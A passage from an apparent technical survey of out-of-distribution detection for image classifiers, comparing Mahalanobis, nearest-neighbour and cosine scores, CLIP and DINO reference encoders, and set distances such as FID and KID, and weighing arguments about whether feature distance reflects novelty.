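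Ren and colleagues suggest that the further training removed features that didn't distinguish the classes. If so, this is good evidence that training on a task makes a network's features better for measuring distance for that task. The high AUROC may be partly due to the larger collection, which could have included the supposedly new classes.

### Distance to the k-th nearest neighbour

Sun and colleagues avoid the Gaussian assumption by using the distance to the k-th nearest training image, after scaling every feature vector to length one. This distance is small where training images are crowded, so setting a threshold on it is much like setting one on their density. *Detecting and Learning Out-of-Distribution Data in the Open world* (2023) describes this as estimating a level set, the region where the density exceeds a chosen level.

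This score has its own assumptions. It treats all directions alike, so in the earlier example with variances of 4 and 0.25, it would ignore the greater spread of the first feature. It also applies one threshold to every class, so false rejections will be more common for rare or varied classes, whose images are more widely spaced. The choice of k also affects rare classes. With k = 200, if a class has fewer than 200 training images, some neighbours must come from other classes, so the distance can be large even for a typical image of that class. This problem doesn't arise with CIFAR-100, which has 500 training images per class.

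Computing the nearest-neighbour score for a new image also requires the features of all the training images. For ImageNet, with 1,024 features per image, that is about 1.2 billion numbers. The Mahalanobis score needs about 2 million, for the class means and the covariance matrix.

The nearest-neighbour score does better on small datasets than on ImageNet. Kim and Yoon found that it had the highest AUROC of 17 methods on CIFAR-10, at 0.918. Across Müller and Hein's 44 ImageNet networks, it wrongly accepted an average of 48.9% of OOD images, compared with 42.5% for the ordinary Mahalanobis score.

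### The length of the feature vector

On ImageNet, the Mahalanobis score works well with some networks and badly with others, and a more accurate classifier isn't always better for detecting out-of-distribution images. Müller and Hein compare SwinV2-B, which classifies 87.1% of ImageNet test images correctly, with ViT-B16, a vision transformer that classifies 84.5% correctly. At the threshold that accepts 95% of ImageNet images, the score also accepts 58.2% of NINCO's out-of-distribution images with SwinV2-B's features, but only 31.3% with ViT-B16's.

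They trace the difference to the length of the feature vector, ‖f‖. If the features of a class were Gaussian, its images would have vectors of nearly equal length. For example, 1,024 independent features with mean 0 and variance 1 give a length of about 32, with a standard deviation of only 0.7. The ViT's features roughly fit this pattern. SwinV2-B's lengths vary much more, both within and between classes, so a single covariance matrix fits its classes poorly. In a typical direction, a class's variance differs from the shared variance by roughly 50% for SwinV2-B and 22% for the ViT.

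As a result, the score depends heavily on the length of the feature vector. With SwinV2-B, images with short feature vectors tend to get small distances whether or not they are OOD. Müller and Hein rescaled the features of the NINCO images and left the ImageNet features unchanged. The score rejected every NINCO image when they doubled the length, and accepted every one when they halved it or even set all the features to zero.

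A vector of zeros can pass as a normal image if it is close enough to some class mean, because the score has an upper limit but no lower one. The squared distances of training images from their own class means always average exactly the number of features, which is 1,024 for SwinV2-B. Real images therefore lie in a wide shell around their class mean, and hardly any lie close to it, but the score also accepts any point nearer the mean.

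Plain one-colour images can pass as normal because they activate the network only weakly, which gives them short feature vectors. Müller and Hein ran 17 tests with simple artificial images such as these, counting a test as failed if more than 10% of the images passed as normal. The score failed 10 tests with SwinV2-B and 14 with a vision transformer based on CLIP. Density models trained on pixels also assign high probability to single-colour images, so moving from pixels to features doesn't by itself remove this weakness.

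Vector length explains the errors on NINCO less fully. Müller and Hein report that natural OOD images, such as those in NINCO, often have longer feature vectors than ImageNet images do, contrary to earlier claims that OOD images have shorter ones. Many of the accepted NINCO images may therefore have small distances because the covariance matrix fits poorly rather than because their vectors are unusually short.

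Müller and Hein's remedy, Mahalanobis++, is to divide every feature vector by its length before computing the class means, covariance matrix and distances. Across five OOD datasets, it lowered the average share of accepted images from 42.5% to 34.9% and improved the result for 41 of the 44 networks. After the change, all three networks passed all 17 artificial-image tests, including the third, a ConvNeXtV2, which had failed five.

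The table gives the percentage of NINCO images accepted at the 95% threshold, so lower is better.

| Network | Mahalanobis | Mahalanobis++ | Cosine | Nearest neighbour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXtV2-L | 34.6 | 18.4 | 27.0 | 38.7 |
| SwinV2-B | 58.2 | 31.3 | 45.9 | 57.2 |
| ViT-B16 | 31.3 | 35.7 | 53.4 | 67.7 |
| ResNet-50 | 69.9 | 61.0 | 64.0 | 83.7 |
| Average of 44 networks | 53.8 | 42.9 | 53.1 | 61.5 |

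ConvNeXtV2-L has the lowest rate of any network, 18.4%. Its developers trained it first on the larger version of ImageNet, which has about 22,000 categories, and then on the usual 1,000 classes. Without the first stage, its rate with the same score is 43.0%. The extra training made a bigger difference than dividing by length did, but the larger dataset may include some of the classes that NINCO treats as new.

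Small changes in training can matter just as much. Müller and Hein tested a second ViT-B16 that started from the same pre-trained network as the one in the table. Its final training used a different learning rate and altered the images differently. The second model is slightly more accurate, at 85.1%, but the ordinary Mahalanobis score accepts 69.8% of NINCO images when it uses this model's features, compared with 31.3% for the first model's. Dividing the features by their length reduces the 69.8% to 45.9%. Müller and Hein don't know why the first model's features suit the score so well.

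### Why direction can carry more than length

Discarding length does little harm partly because of how a classifier chooses a label. Each class score is a weighted sum of the features plus a constant. Doubling all the features doubles every weighted sum, so if we ignore the constants, the class with the highest score stays the same. The label therefore depends almost entirely on the direction of the feature vector, while the length mainly affects the classifier's confidence. Length can vary with things that don't change the label, such as how strongly an image activates the network.

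Cosine distance also ignores length, but on average it does no better than the ordinary Mahalanobis score (53.1% against 53.8%). Its weakness is that it gives every direction equal weight. The Mahalanobis score adjusts for how much the training images vary in each direction, but it is sensitive to length. Mahalanobis++ makes the same adjustment without being sensitive to length, and another cosine-based method beat it on NINCO for only two of the 44 networks.

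With SwinV2-B, ignoring length is a large improvement even without the adjustment for variance. Switching to cosine distance lowers the share of NINCO images accepted from 58.2% to 45.9%. With the ViT, whose feature lengths vary little, losing the adjustment makes the results much worse, and the same switch raises the share from 31.3% to 53.4%. Dividing the ViT's features by their length while keeping the adjustment raises it only to 35.7%, so length carries a little useful information for that network.

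### Distance to the convex hull of the features

The distance to the convex hull of the training images can also be measured in feature space. Yousefzadeh (2022), in *Decision Boundaries and Convex Hulls in the Feature Space*, tried this with a CIFAR-10 network whose last hidden layer has only 64 features. Every test image still lay outside the hull. This is consistent with the rule of thumb for random points in a ball. By that rule, a hull in 64 dimensions needs about 67 million points before it is likely to contain a new one, and CIFAR-10 has far fewer.

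Most test images lay relatively close to the hull and far from the decision boundaries, which wasn't the case in pixel space. Ambiguous images lay far from the hull and close to a boundary. Yousefzadeh therefore proposes using both distances to find images that the classifier is likely to confuse.

The distance to a decision boundary is also much easier to compute in feature space. Let w₁ and w₂ be the weights for two classes and b₁ and b₂ their constants. The boundary between the classes is flat, and its distance from the feature vector f is |(w₁ − w₂) · f + b₁ − b₂| / ‖w₁ − w₂‖. (Yousefzadeh's full method also accounts for the other classes and the constraint that features can't be negative.) Any image whose features lie closer to f than the nearest boundary will get the same label. In pixel space, the boundaries curve in complicated ways, and a search for the closest point on them can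 miss it.

Hull distance alone is a poor defence against adversarial examples. Yousefzadeh found that two standard methods of making them, DeepFool and PGD, move images towards the hull in feature space. The altered images look more normal by this measure, although their closeness to a decision boundary still reveals them.

### Refinements from 2026

The scores above use only the distance to the closest class or to the closest training images. Kim and Yoon also use the spread of an image's distances to all the class means. If the features form tight, evenly spaced clusters, an in-distribution image is close to one mean and about equally far from all the others. Suppose one image has squared distances of 4, 20, 20 and 20 to four class means, and another has 4, 8, 8 and 8. The smallest distance is the same, but the variances are 48 and 3, so the first image belongs much more clearly to one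 class.

The MahaVar score is the smallest squared distance minus α times the variance, computed after dividing each feature vector by its length. With α = 0.05, the two images score 1.6 and 3.85, so the second is more unusual. The table shows the percentage of OOD images accepted at the 95% threshold, averaged over three ImageNet networks (ResNet-50, Swin-B and ViT-B).

| OOD images | Mahalanobis | Mahalanobis++ | MahaVar |
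|---|---|---|---|
| SSB-hard | 85.0 | 78.5 | 75.9 |
| NINCO | 73.8 | 62.0 | 59.0 |
| iNaturalist (plants and animals) | 47.9 | 22.2 | 16.1 |
| Textures | 51.4 | 35.3 | 35.8 |
| OpenImage-O (varied photographs) | 56.3 | 39.2 | 36.8 |
| Average | 62.9 | 47.4 | 44.7 |

Most of the improvement over the original score comes from dividing by length, and the variance adds a smaller gain on every set except textures. The variance alone is nearly useless, accepting 88.9% of OOD images. Choosing α also requires some OOD images for validation, whereas Mahalanobis++ has nothing to tune. These averages aren't comparable with Müller and Hein's because the networks differ.

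Kim and Yoon also point out that a thousand class means can be equally far from one another only in a space of at least 999 dimensions, but ViT-B has only 768 features. Adding the variance raised ViT-B's AUROC by only 0.003, compared with about 0.012 for the other two networks.

*Don't Collapse Your Features* (Ray, 2026) also uses several layers. It joins the features of an early layer, which respond more to texture, with those of the last hidden layer, divides by length and computes Mahalanobis distances. A small additional network then combines the distance with the largest cosine similarity and the uncertainty of the class probabilities. With CIFAR-10 as the training data, this method reached an average AUROC of 0.948, against 0.897 for the nearest-neighbour score. The comparison favours Ray's method because he trained the additional network partly on 5,000 SVHN images, and SVHN was also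 one of his three test sets. Another was random noise, which is usually easy to detect.

Ray's other result complicates the case for using the classifier's own features. He added a training penalty that pulls the features of each class closer to their mean. Classification accuracy rose, but the average AUROC fell from 0.948 to 0.937. The drop is small and comes from one kind of network on one small dataset. Still, it suggests that discarding more of the variation within a class can improve classification while making the classifier slightly worse at detecting unfamiliar images.

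*ReMaD* (Bolluyt and Comaniciu, 2026) addresses a different weakness of the Mahalanobis score. The score divides by the variance in each direction, so it magnifies small differences in directions where the training images barely vary. In a direction with a variance of 0.0001, for example, a difference of 0.05 counts as a distance of 5. *ReMaD* keeps only the directions with the most variance, enough to account for 99% of the total, or 95% if many directions each contribute a little.

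They tested this on networks trained to match images with text rather than to classify images. In such networks, a given dataset is likely to leave many feature directions almost unused. For one of them, SigLIP 2, with ImageNet as the in-distribution data, the AUROC on far-OOD images was 0.652 for Euclidean distance, 0.856 for the ordinary Mahalanobis score and 0.905 for the reduced one. On near-OOD images, the reduction raised the AUROC from 0.706 to 0.736, but the share of these images accepted at the 95% threshold fell only from 74.1% to 73.5%.

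## The case for measuring distance with a separate pretrained network

When a classifier mistakes cats for dogs, a distance computed from its own features may not show that the cats are unusual, because the label and the distance depend on the same features. Measuring distance with a separate reference encoder, trained on a far wider range of images, can avoid this problem. If the encoder's training data included both cats and dogs, it can place the cats well away from the classifier's training images.

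Benchmarks have a similar problem when researchers choose the groups by how well detectors do on them, as with OpenOOD's near group for ImageNet. The CLIP distances that Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier used for their groups don't depend on any detector's results. The same distances apply to every classifier trained on the same images. Pixel distances share that advantage, but they change a great deal when a photograph shifts slightly.

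### How training decides which images are similar

CLIP consists of two networks, one for images and one for text. The survey *Recent Advances in Out-of-Distribution Detection with CLIP-Like Models* (2025) describes CLIP's training as contrastive learning on large collections of images with text, such as LAION-400M. Each training step takes a batch of images with their captions, computes the cosine similarity between every image and every caption, and adjusts both networks to raise the similarity between each image and its own caption and lower all the others. For a batch of 1,000 pairs, this means raising 1,000 similarities and lowering 999,000.

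CLIP's training compares images with captions, never with each other, so two images end up close together when similar captions fit them. "A dog on a lawn" fits a photograph and a half-brightness copy of it about equally well. Captions often mention that a picture is a sketch, so CLIP's features can also reflect style. But captions rarely describe the texture of the grass, so training gives CLIP little reason to preserve it.

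DINO trains on images without captions or labels. Two copies of a network, called the student and the teacher, receive different crops of the same image, often with altered colours. Training adjusts the student to match the teacher's output, while the teacher's weights follow a slow average of the student's. According to *Rethinking Feature Conditioning for Robust Forged Media Detection* (2026), DINOv2 applied the method to a larger, curated collection of images. DINOv3 used a teacher with seven billion parameters and added Gram anchoring, which keeps the features of small image regions from deteriorating during long training. DINO's training rewards similar features for images that differ only in framing or colour, so the features of a darkened photograph should stay close to those of the original.

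DINOv2 also hides parts of the image from the student and trains it to predict the missing features. *Equipping Vision Foundation Model with Mixture of Experts for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) suggests that this preserves details that CLIP loses.

*Exposing flaws of generative model evaluation metrics* (Stein, Cresswell and colleagues, 2023) includes heatmaps of the parts of an image that most affect a distance. In portraits, the most important regions for Inception-V3, a classifier trained on ImageNet, were typically outside the face. For CLIP they were mainly the lips and eyes, and for DINOv2 the structure of the whole picture. The heatmaps cover only a few images, but they fit what one would expect from each kind of training.

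### Distances between whole sets of images

Researchers often use a reference encoder to compare whole sets of images. One common distribution distance is the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which needs a kernel, a function k that gives the similarity of two feature vectors. If x and x′ are random images from one set, and y and y′ are random images from the other, then

MMD² = average k(x, x′) + average k(y, y′) − 2 × average k(x, y).

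If both sets come from the same distribution, images are as similar across the sets as within them, and the result is close to zero.

The Fréchet distance uses only the mean μ and the covariance matrix Σ of each set's features:

FD² = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁^½ Σ₂ Σ₁^½)^½),

where Tr is the sum of the entries on the diagonal. With a single feature, this reduces to (μ₁ − μ₂)² + (σ₁ − σ₂)², where σ is the standard deviation. If one set has mean 3 and standard deviation 1, and the other has mean 5 and standard deviation 2, then FD² = 4 + 1 = 5. On Inception-V3 features, the squared value is known as the Fréchet Inception distance (FID).

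The kernel inception distance (KID) is the squared MMD with the kernel (x · y / d + 1)³, where d is the number of features. It is named after the Inception network, but researchers also compute it on other features. With a single feature, it equals 3(a₁ − b₁)² + 3(a₂ − b₂)² + (a₃ − b₃)², where a₁, a₂ and a₃ are the averages of the values, their squares and their cubes in one set, and b₁, b₂ and b₃ are the same averages in the other set.

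The Fréchet distance and KID can both miss obvious differences. The values 0, 1, 9 and 10 have mean 5 and standard deviation 4.53. A bell curve with the same mean and standard deviation peaks at 5, where the four values have a gap, yet the Fréchet distance between the two is zero. KID is also zero, because both distributions are symmetric about 5 and so have the same average cube. An MMD with a kernel that fades smoothly with distance, such as a Gaussian, would detect the gap.

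### Evidence from image generators

Much of the early evidence for pretrained features comes from work on image generators, where researchers measure how far a set of generated images is from a set of real ones. Xu and colleagues compared 2,000 real photographs with another 2,000, and replaced a growing share of the second set with generated images. A useful distance should increase with that share.

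In pixel space, MMD rose, but two other measures failed. The Wasserstein distance is the smallest average distance that the images of one set would have to move to turn it into the other. It hardly changed, possibly because the sets were too small. A nearest-neighbour test counts how often an image's closest neighbour comes from its own set. For real photographs, this share should rise as the sets become easier to tell apart, but it fell. Both measures worked when they used features from a network trained on ImageNet.

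When Xu and colleagues shifted some real photographs by up to four pixels or rotated them by up to 15 degrees, every pixel-based measure indicated that the photographs came from a different distribution, while the feature-based measures barely changed.

Another experiment in the same study used a network with random weights instead of the trained one. MMD still distinguished generated images from real ones, but the Wasserstein distance became unstable and the nearest-neighbour test less sensitive. Some of the advantage over pixels therefore comes from the network's structure rather than its training, which complicates the case for pretraining.

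Xu and colleagues found that switching between three ImageNet-trained networks made little difference. Stein and colleagues compared a wider range of encoders on 41 generators and found that the choice matters a lot. With the encoder fixed, Fréchet and kernel distances ranked the generators almost identically. But Inception features favoured GANs, an older type of generator, over diffusion models, and DINOv2 features did not, which agreed better with human viewers. (In one comparison in *Anomaly Score* (2023), Inception features matched human errors better than DINOv2 features did.)

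Researchers have since moved towards DINOv2. *Feature Likelihood Divergence* (2023) switched to it on Stein and colleagues' advice, and suggests that Inception responds differently to ImageNet's training images because it was trained on them. *Evaluating Synthetic Skin Lesion Images for Classifier Training* (2026) uses DINOv2 for nearly all its feature-based measures and keeps Inception mainly for comparison with older work.

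### Sorting OOD datasets by CLIP distance

Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier computed four distances between each training set and eight OOD datasets, all on CLIP features scaled to length one:

- the Fréchet distance between the two sets
- the KID between the two sets
- the average angle-based distance from an OOD image to the closest class mean
- the average cosine distance from an OOD image to the closest class name, where CLIP's text network converts the names into vectors.

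The four distances were put on a common scale before the datasets were clustered. The table shows two of the distances and the resulting groups for two training sets. Places365 contains images of scenes, and Textures contains close-ups of surfaces.

| OOD images | CIFAR-10: Fréchet | CIFAR-10: class mean | Group | TinyImageNet: Fréchet | TinyImageNet: class mean | Group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
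| CIFAR-100 | 0.16 | 0.81 | near | 0.22 | 0.80 | near |
| SVHN | 0.70 | 0.86 | mid | 0.79 | 0.87 | far |
| Textures | 0.67 | 1.06 | far | 0.47 | 0.93 | mid |
| Places365 | 0.64 | 1.15 | far | 0.39 | 0.98 | mid |

SVHN's distances to CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet hardly differ, but it falls into a different group for each. The distances for scenes and textures change more, and are much smaller to TinyImageNet than to CIFAR-10. A test set's group therefore depends on the other test sets, and adding or removing one could move another into a different group.

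Distance to the class names gives strange results. By this measure, house numbers are closer to CIFAR-10 (0.774) than the photographs of CIFAR-100 are (0.789). It was also the measure that was unstable across versions of CLIP, with an average Spearman correlation of 0.58 and a lowest value of −0.33. Leaving this measure out didn't change the groups.

The average correlations on the other three measures were between 0.91 and 0.95. With only eight datasets, though, two rankings can still differ noticeably at the minimum correlation of 0.83. If one dataset moves three places and the three it passes each move by one, the correlation is 1 − (6 × 12)/504 = 0.86.

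### Which detection scores work at which distance

Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier then tested 22 methods of scoring images on classifiers trained on four datasets. For VGG-13, a conventional network trained from scratch, the best methods for near-OOD images mostly used the class scores, such as the largest one. For mid and far images, methods based on the geometry of the features became more competitive, such as those using the angle between the feature vector and the classifier's weights for each class, or the distance to the decision boundaries.

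They attribute this to the length of the feature vector, which can give a far-OOD image a high class score but does not affect angles.

For fine-tuned vision transformers, by contrast, the most successful scores often measured how much of the feature vector lies outside the main directions in which the training features vary. The best score therefore depends on both the severity of the shift and the classifier's own features.

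Dividing images only into near and far hides some of these differences. For a transformer trained on CIFAR-100, eight scores tied for best on a single far group. With three groups, one score stood out for the mid group and two for the far group. This is some evidence that CLIP distances carry information about other classifiers, even though CLIP was not used to train them.

The researchers also tried to predict which scores would be competitive for a new classifier without any OOD images for it. They trained a simple model on VGG-13 networks to make this prediction from eight measurements of neural collapse, such as how tightly the features of each class cluster and how evenly the class means are spaced. When they applied the model to ResNet-18 networks, it shortlisted about eight of the 22 scores for each network.

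The table uses the paper's measure of error to show how much worse the best score on the shortlist was than the best of all 22. Lower is better.

| OOD group | Predicted shortlist | Random shortlist of the same size | Best single score, always used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near | 0.93 | 1.46 | 2.08 |
| Mid | 0.88 | 1.38 | 3.56 |
| Far | 0.50 | 1.43 | 2.57 |

The predicted shortlist cuts the loss by 55% to 80% compared with always using the same score. But a random shortlist also does much better than a single score, because it has eight chances to include a good one. The comparison also assumes that the user picks the best score on the list, which would normally require OOD images. The method doesn't transfer far, since the predicted shortlist did about as well as a random one on 47 ImageNet models and on fine-tuned transformers.

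### Detecting OOD images with CLIP and DINO features

Reference encoders can also score single images. *Adapting Contrastive Language-Image Pretrained (CLIP) Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2023) compared 25 pretrained networks and found that a large CLIP model beat networks trained on ImageNet labels, even when ImageNet was the in-distribution data. This directly supports the idea that broad training can be more useful than training on the classifier's own task.

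Zhao and colleagues compared several encoders of the same size without training them further, again with ImageNet as the in-distribution data. They used nearest-neighbour distance for DINOv2 and reported the best of four scores for each CLIP-type model. At the 95% threshold, DINOv2 accepted 29.3% of the images in four standard OOD sets, compared with 54.2% for SigCLIP, a variant of CLIP. On two sets meant to be harder, ImageNet-O and NINCO, the figures were 8.9% and 77.2%.

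Surprisingly, DINOv2 did better on the harder sets, possibly because the standard sets include Places. Many Places images contain ImageNet objects, so some of the DINOv2 answers counted as errors may be correct.

Training DINOv2 further on ImageNet made its results worse on three of the four standard sets. Ren and colleagues found that further training on CIFAR-100 improved their vision transformer's results, but its features were much weaker for this purpose to begin with, so it had more to gain. Whether training on the classifier's task helps seems to depend on how good the encoder's features already are.

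*Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning* (Barkley, Culbertson and Fridovich-Keil, 2026) uses DINOv3 with frozen weights. It fits one Gaussian to the features of all the in-distribution images, ignoring their labels, and uses only the Mahalanobis distance to that Gaussian. This distance is the D₀ in the relative Mahalanobis score, and it works well by itself with DINOv3's features. The table shows AUROCs for three sizes of DINOv3. ImageNet-200 is a 200-class subset of ImageNet.

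| Size | CIFAR-10 v. CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 v. SVHN | ImageNet-200 v. NINCO | ImageNet-200 v. SSB-hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.864 | 0.997 | 0.700 | 0.714 |
| Base | 0.923 | 0.990 | 0.800 | 0.795 |
| Large | 0.970 | 0.983 | 0.908 | 0.865 |

Larger encoders do much better on near-OOD images and slightly worse on SVHN house numbers. Resolution can't explain the CIFAR and SVHN results, because Barkley and colleagues first reduced all of those images to 32 by 32 pixels. For comparison, the probability estimated by a diffusion model trained on pixels has an AUROC of only 0.091 for CIFAR-10 against SVHN, the same failure that Nalisnick and colleagues found with Glow.

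Barkley and colleagues also tested a more elaborate method that trains a small diffusion model on the features. On the two ImageNet-200 tests, its average AUROC differed from Mahalanobis distance's by 0.093 with the small encoder but by 0.005 with the large one. As with the image generators, the choice of formula matters less when the encoder is good.

The choice of final layer can still affect how many out-of-distribution images a classifier accepts. *Variational Filtering for Bayesian Last Layers with an Independent Binary Probit Surrogate* (2026) trains three kinds of final layer on the same DINOv3 features and scores images by the classifier's confidence instead of a distance. With CIFAR-10 as the training data, the share of SVHN images accepted ranged from 0.8% to 3.2% across the three layers.

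### Familiar test images and shared gaps

CLIP and DINO may do well on these tests because their training data already contained the supposedly new classes. The 2025 survey of CLIP-like models calls this information leakage and says test sets of common objects inevitably overlap with CLIP's training data. The overlap is hard to check for DINOv2 because, as *Fréchet Wavelet Distance* (2023) points out, its training data are not public.

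A defender of this approach can reply that the encoder is meant to be trained on the new classes. The distance should show whether an image is new to the classifier, and an encoder trained on both cats and dogs is better suited to this than one trained only on dogs. This is a good argument when the classifier will be used on ordinary photographs. It doesn't show that the distance will work on images unlike anything in the encoder's training data, which may be the most dangerous unfamiliar inputs.

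The survey therefore recommends testing on specialised images, such as microscope slides of tissue and satellite pictures. Barkley and colleagues' image tests use everyday photographs, faces and house numbers, so they can't resolve the question. Another option is to retrain an encoder without the images most similar to the test set, as researchers have done with CLIP to study its accuracy, but retraining is expensive.

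Agreement between encoders is weaker evidence when their training data has the same gaps. Suppose each of three encoders has a 10% chance of misplacing a dataset. If their errors are independent, all three will misplace it in only one case in 1,000. If they share the same gaps, all three may misplace it in 10% of cases, and their agreement is no more reliable than a single encoder's result. The three encoders that Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier compared were all versions of CLIP. Agreement between CLIP and DINOv2 would be more convincing, because CLIP learns from images with captions and DINOv2 from images alone, though their training sets may still lack the same kinds of pictures.

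Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier note that CLIP is poor at telling apart aircraft variants or flower species, and that a scratched machine part can lie close to an undamaged one in its feature space. DINO features may have a different weakness. According to *DINOv3* (2025), an object detector built on the model's frozen features did well on pictures of familiar objects under six kinds of distribution shift. This stability helps with recognising objects, but it could also keep the measured distance small when an image's appearance has changed a lot.

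Even a perfect encoder's distances wouldn't reflect how a particular classifier works. A classifier that relies on texture may confidently mislabel images that CLIP places far away if they share a texture with one of its classes, and it may easily reject images that CLIP places nearby. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier acknowledge that they haven't compared their groups with how difficult the images are for a classifier. They suggest grouping OOD datasets by how well detectors perform on a separate set of models, then checking whether those groups match the CLIP-based ones.

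## The case against treating distance as a test of being out of distribution

The methods in the previous sections measure distance differently, but most count an image as OOD if it is far from the training data. Li and colleagues argue that this is a mistake when the features come from a classifier trained only on in-distribution images. Feature distance measures how unusual an image's features are, which doesn't always match whether the image came from a different distribution. For example, a dog's features may resemble a truck's if the classifier was only trained to tell cars from trucks.

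The probability that an image x is OOD depends on the ratio p(x | OOD) / p(x), where p(x) is the density of the training distribution at x. Distance to the training data is at best a substitute for p(x). Ranking images by low p(x) gives the right order if p(x | OOD) is constant, meaning that OOD images are spread evenly over the space. Images spread evenly over pixel space would nearly all be noise, but an even spread over a feature space would produce different images. Choosing a space therefore also means guessing which OOD images will turn up.

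Li and colleagues illustrate the problem with one number per image. In-distribution values are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and OOD values with mean 2 and the same standard deviation. Scoring images by distance from the training mean gives an AUROC of 0.855. Scoring higher values as more unusual gives 0.921, because very low values are almost never OOD. But if the OOD values had mean −2, scoring higher values as more unusual would give only 0.079, and there is no way to tell from the training data which rule to use.

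### Overlapping features

To test whether features can overlap, Li and colleagues trained ResNet-18, a small standard network, only on CIFAR-10's airplanes, cats and trucks. It classified 95% of test images correctly. When they used Mahalanobis distance to detect dogs, the AUROC was 0.537, barely better than guessing, because the dogs' features almost entirely overlapped with the cats'.

A different distance formula can't separate images with the same features. Class scores don't help either, since the network computes them from those features. In a similar test, a classifier for cars and trucks labelled dogs as trucks about as confidently as it labelled real trucks.

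*Beyond the Class Subspace* (2026) analyses this problem with a linear model, in which training keeps only the directions that help to predict the label. Any shift at right angles to those directions leaves the features almost unchanged. For instance, if height is enough to tell trucks from cars, the features may not respond to colour, and then no distance between features will detect an unfamiliar colour.

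An experiment in Balachandran's *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) suggests that distance can work well when the network has learned suitable features. The networks had learned all the classes of CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100, but Balachandran left one class, or a group of five, out of the reference images used to compute distances. The better of Mahalanobis and nearest-neighbour distance then detected the missing classes with AUROCs of 0.81 to 1.00. These networks had also been pretrained on ImageNet, so the comparison with the dog experiment isn't exact, but it suggests that the dogs went undetected because of what the network had learned, not because of the distance formula.

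The three-class network is an extreme case, so Li and colleagues also tested four networks trained on all 1,000 ImageNet classes. For each network, they trained a linear classifier on both in-distribution and OOD features, then tested it on new images. This gave the classifier an advantage over an ordinary detector, which isn't trained on OOD features. It still couldn't fully separate ImageNet from ImageNet-OOD, a set of images from the larger ImageNet collection whose classes don't overlap with the usual 1,000. Li and colleagues call the remaining error, one minus the classifier's AUROC, irreducible.

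That claim is slightly too strong, because a linear classifier isn't always the best possible detector. If in-distribution images have a feature value near 0 and OOD images have values near −3 and 3, distance from the mean separates them perfectly, while a weighted sum does no better than chance. The error is also irreducible only for a given network, since another network might compute features that differ between in-distribution and OOD images.

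### Irrelevant directions

Irrelevant directions in feature space can hide a clear difference between OOD and training images, as Ren and colleagues found with CIFAR-100. Suppose each feature has variance 1 and the OOD images differ from the training images only in the first feature, by 3 on average. Distance from the training mean along that feature alone has an AUROC of 0.97. With 999 irrelevant features added, the squared distance of a training image averages 1,000, with a standard deviation of about 45. The average for OOD images is only 9 higher, so the AUROC falls to about 0.56.

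Keeping only the relevant directions would help, but this requires knowing which ones they are. Li and colleagues ran principal component analysis, which finds the directions of greatest variance, on the in-distribution and OOD features together. They kept the first 32, 64, 128 or 256 directions, whichever gave the highest AUROC. This raised the AUROC of Mahalanobis distance by more than 10 percentage points on average. A little of that gain comes from choosing the number of directions by its score on the test data.

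The best directions for one OOD dataset don't suit others. With a small vision transformer, the 32 directions chosen for ImageNet-OOD improved detection on that dataset but made detection much worse on textures and on iNaturalist's plants and animals. In the example above, keeping only the first feature would reduce the AUROC to 0.5 for OOD images that differ in the second. The relative Mahalanobis score, which needs only training data, helped the ResNets on ImageNet-OOD but made little difference or made detection worse with the transformers.

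The two failures account for most of the error, which Li and colleagues divide into three parts. Suppose the AUROC is 0.78 for ordinary Mahalanobis distance, 0.90 with the best directions, and 0.92 for the linear classifier trained on both kinds of features. The total error of 0.22 then splits as follows:

| Part of the error | Calculation | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Overlapping features | 1 − 0.92 | 0.08 |
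| Irrelevant directions | 0.90 − 0.78 | 0.12 |
| Everything else | 0.92 − 0.90 | 0.02 |

For the vision transformers tested, the last part was close to zero. If someone could identify the relevant directions in advance, Mahalanobis distance would do nearly as well as the linear classifier.

Balachandran independently measured the same kind of gap. For a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-100, with CIFAR-10 as the OOD data, a linear classifier trained on both datasets reached an AUROC of 0.953, while the better of the two distances reached only 0.635. In separate tests, mostly on text and scanned documents, the gap was usually between 0.02 and 0.10 for near-OOD data. It was only 0.001 for CIFAR-10 against SVHN house numbers, so the objection matters much less when the OOD images are obviously different.

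An earlier version of Balachandran's study reported that the gap grows as OOD data get closer to the training data, with a correlation of −0.79 between gap and distance. Balachandran has retracted this result because the distance measure was itself a detector's score, which made the comparison circular. With distances from a separate encoder, the correlation was −0.035.

Some results are poor because the "OOD" class was among those the network had trained on. On a benchmark of scanned documents, this flaw gave one detector an AUROC of 0.326, which is worse than guessing. After retraining without that class, the AUROC was 0.911. But Balachandran checked 24 standard pairs of image datasets and found none with this flaw, so it can't explain the failures on ordinary image benchmarks.

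### Larger models and more data

Li and colleagues compared twelve networks of different sizes and found that detection improves only slowly with size. On ImageNet-OOD, even the largest network, DINOv2 ViT-G/14, had more than 5% irreducible error. The best of six detection methods performed much worse than the linear classifier at every size. Computing Mahalanobis distance along the best directions closed much of that gap.

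Detection by class probability also improved with scale. At the 95% threshold, a detector using the largest class probability accepted 83.2% of ImageNet-OOD images as in-distribution with ResNet-18 and 56.2% with ViT-G/14.

In a wider comparison of 54 networks, more accurate classifiers were generally better at detection. Above about 75% accuracy, the training data mattered more. Networks first trained on the larger ImageNet collection did much better on ImageNet-OOD than others of similar accuracy. But the ImageNet-OOD images come from that collection, so these networks had probably already learned about the supposedly new classes.

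### Training features to preserve distances

One reply is to prevent the overlap during training. *Uncertainty Quantification in Machine Learning for Engineering Design and Health Prognostics* (2023), a tutorial, calls the overlap feature collapse. Several methods try to avoid it by making distances between features follow distances between inputs. If h(x) stands for the features of image x, the aim is that for every pair of images,

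L₁ · d(x, x′) ≤ ‖h(x) − h(x′)‖ ≤ L₂ · d(x, x′), where 0 < L₁ < L₂.

The left side keeps different images from getting the same features, and the right side keeps small changes to an image from causing large changes in its features.

Three well-known methods pursue this aim in different ways:

- DUQ (deterministic uncertainty quantification) penalises the network during training if its features change too little or too much when the input changes slightly. It then measures the distance to a centre for each class.
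- SNGP (spectral-normalized neural Gaussian process) limits how much each layer can stretch distances, a technique called spectral normalisation. Its output layer is a Gaussian process, a model whose uncertainty grows with distance from the training features.
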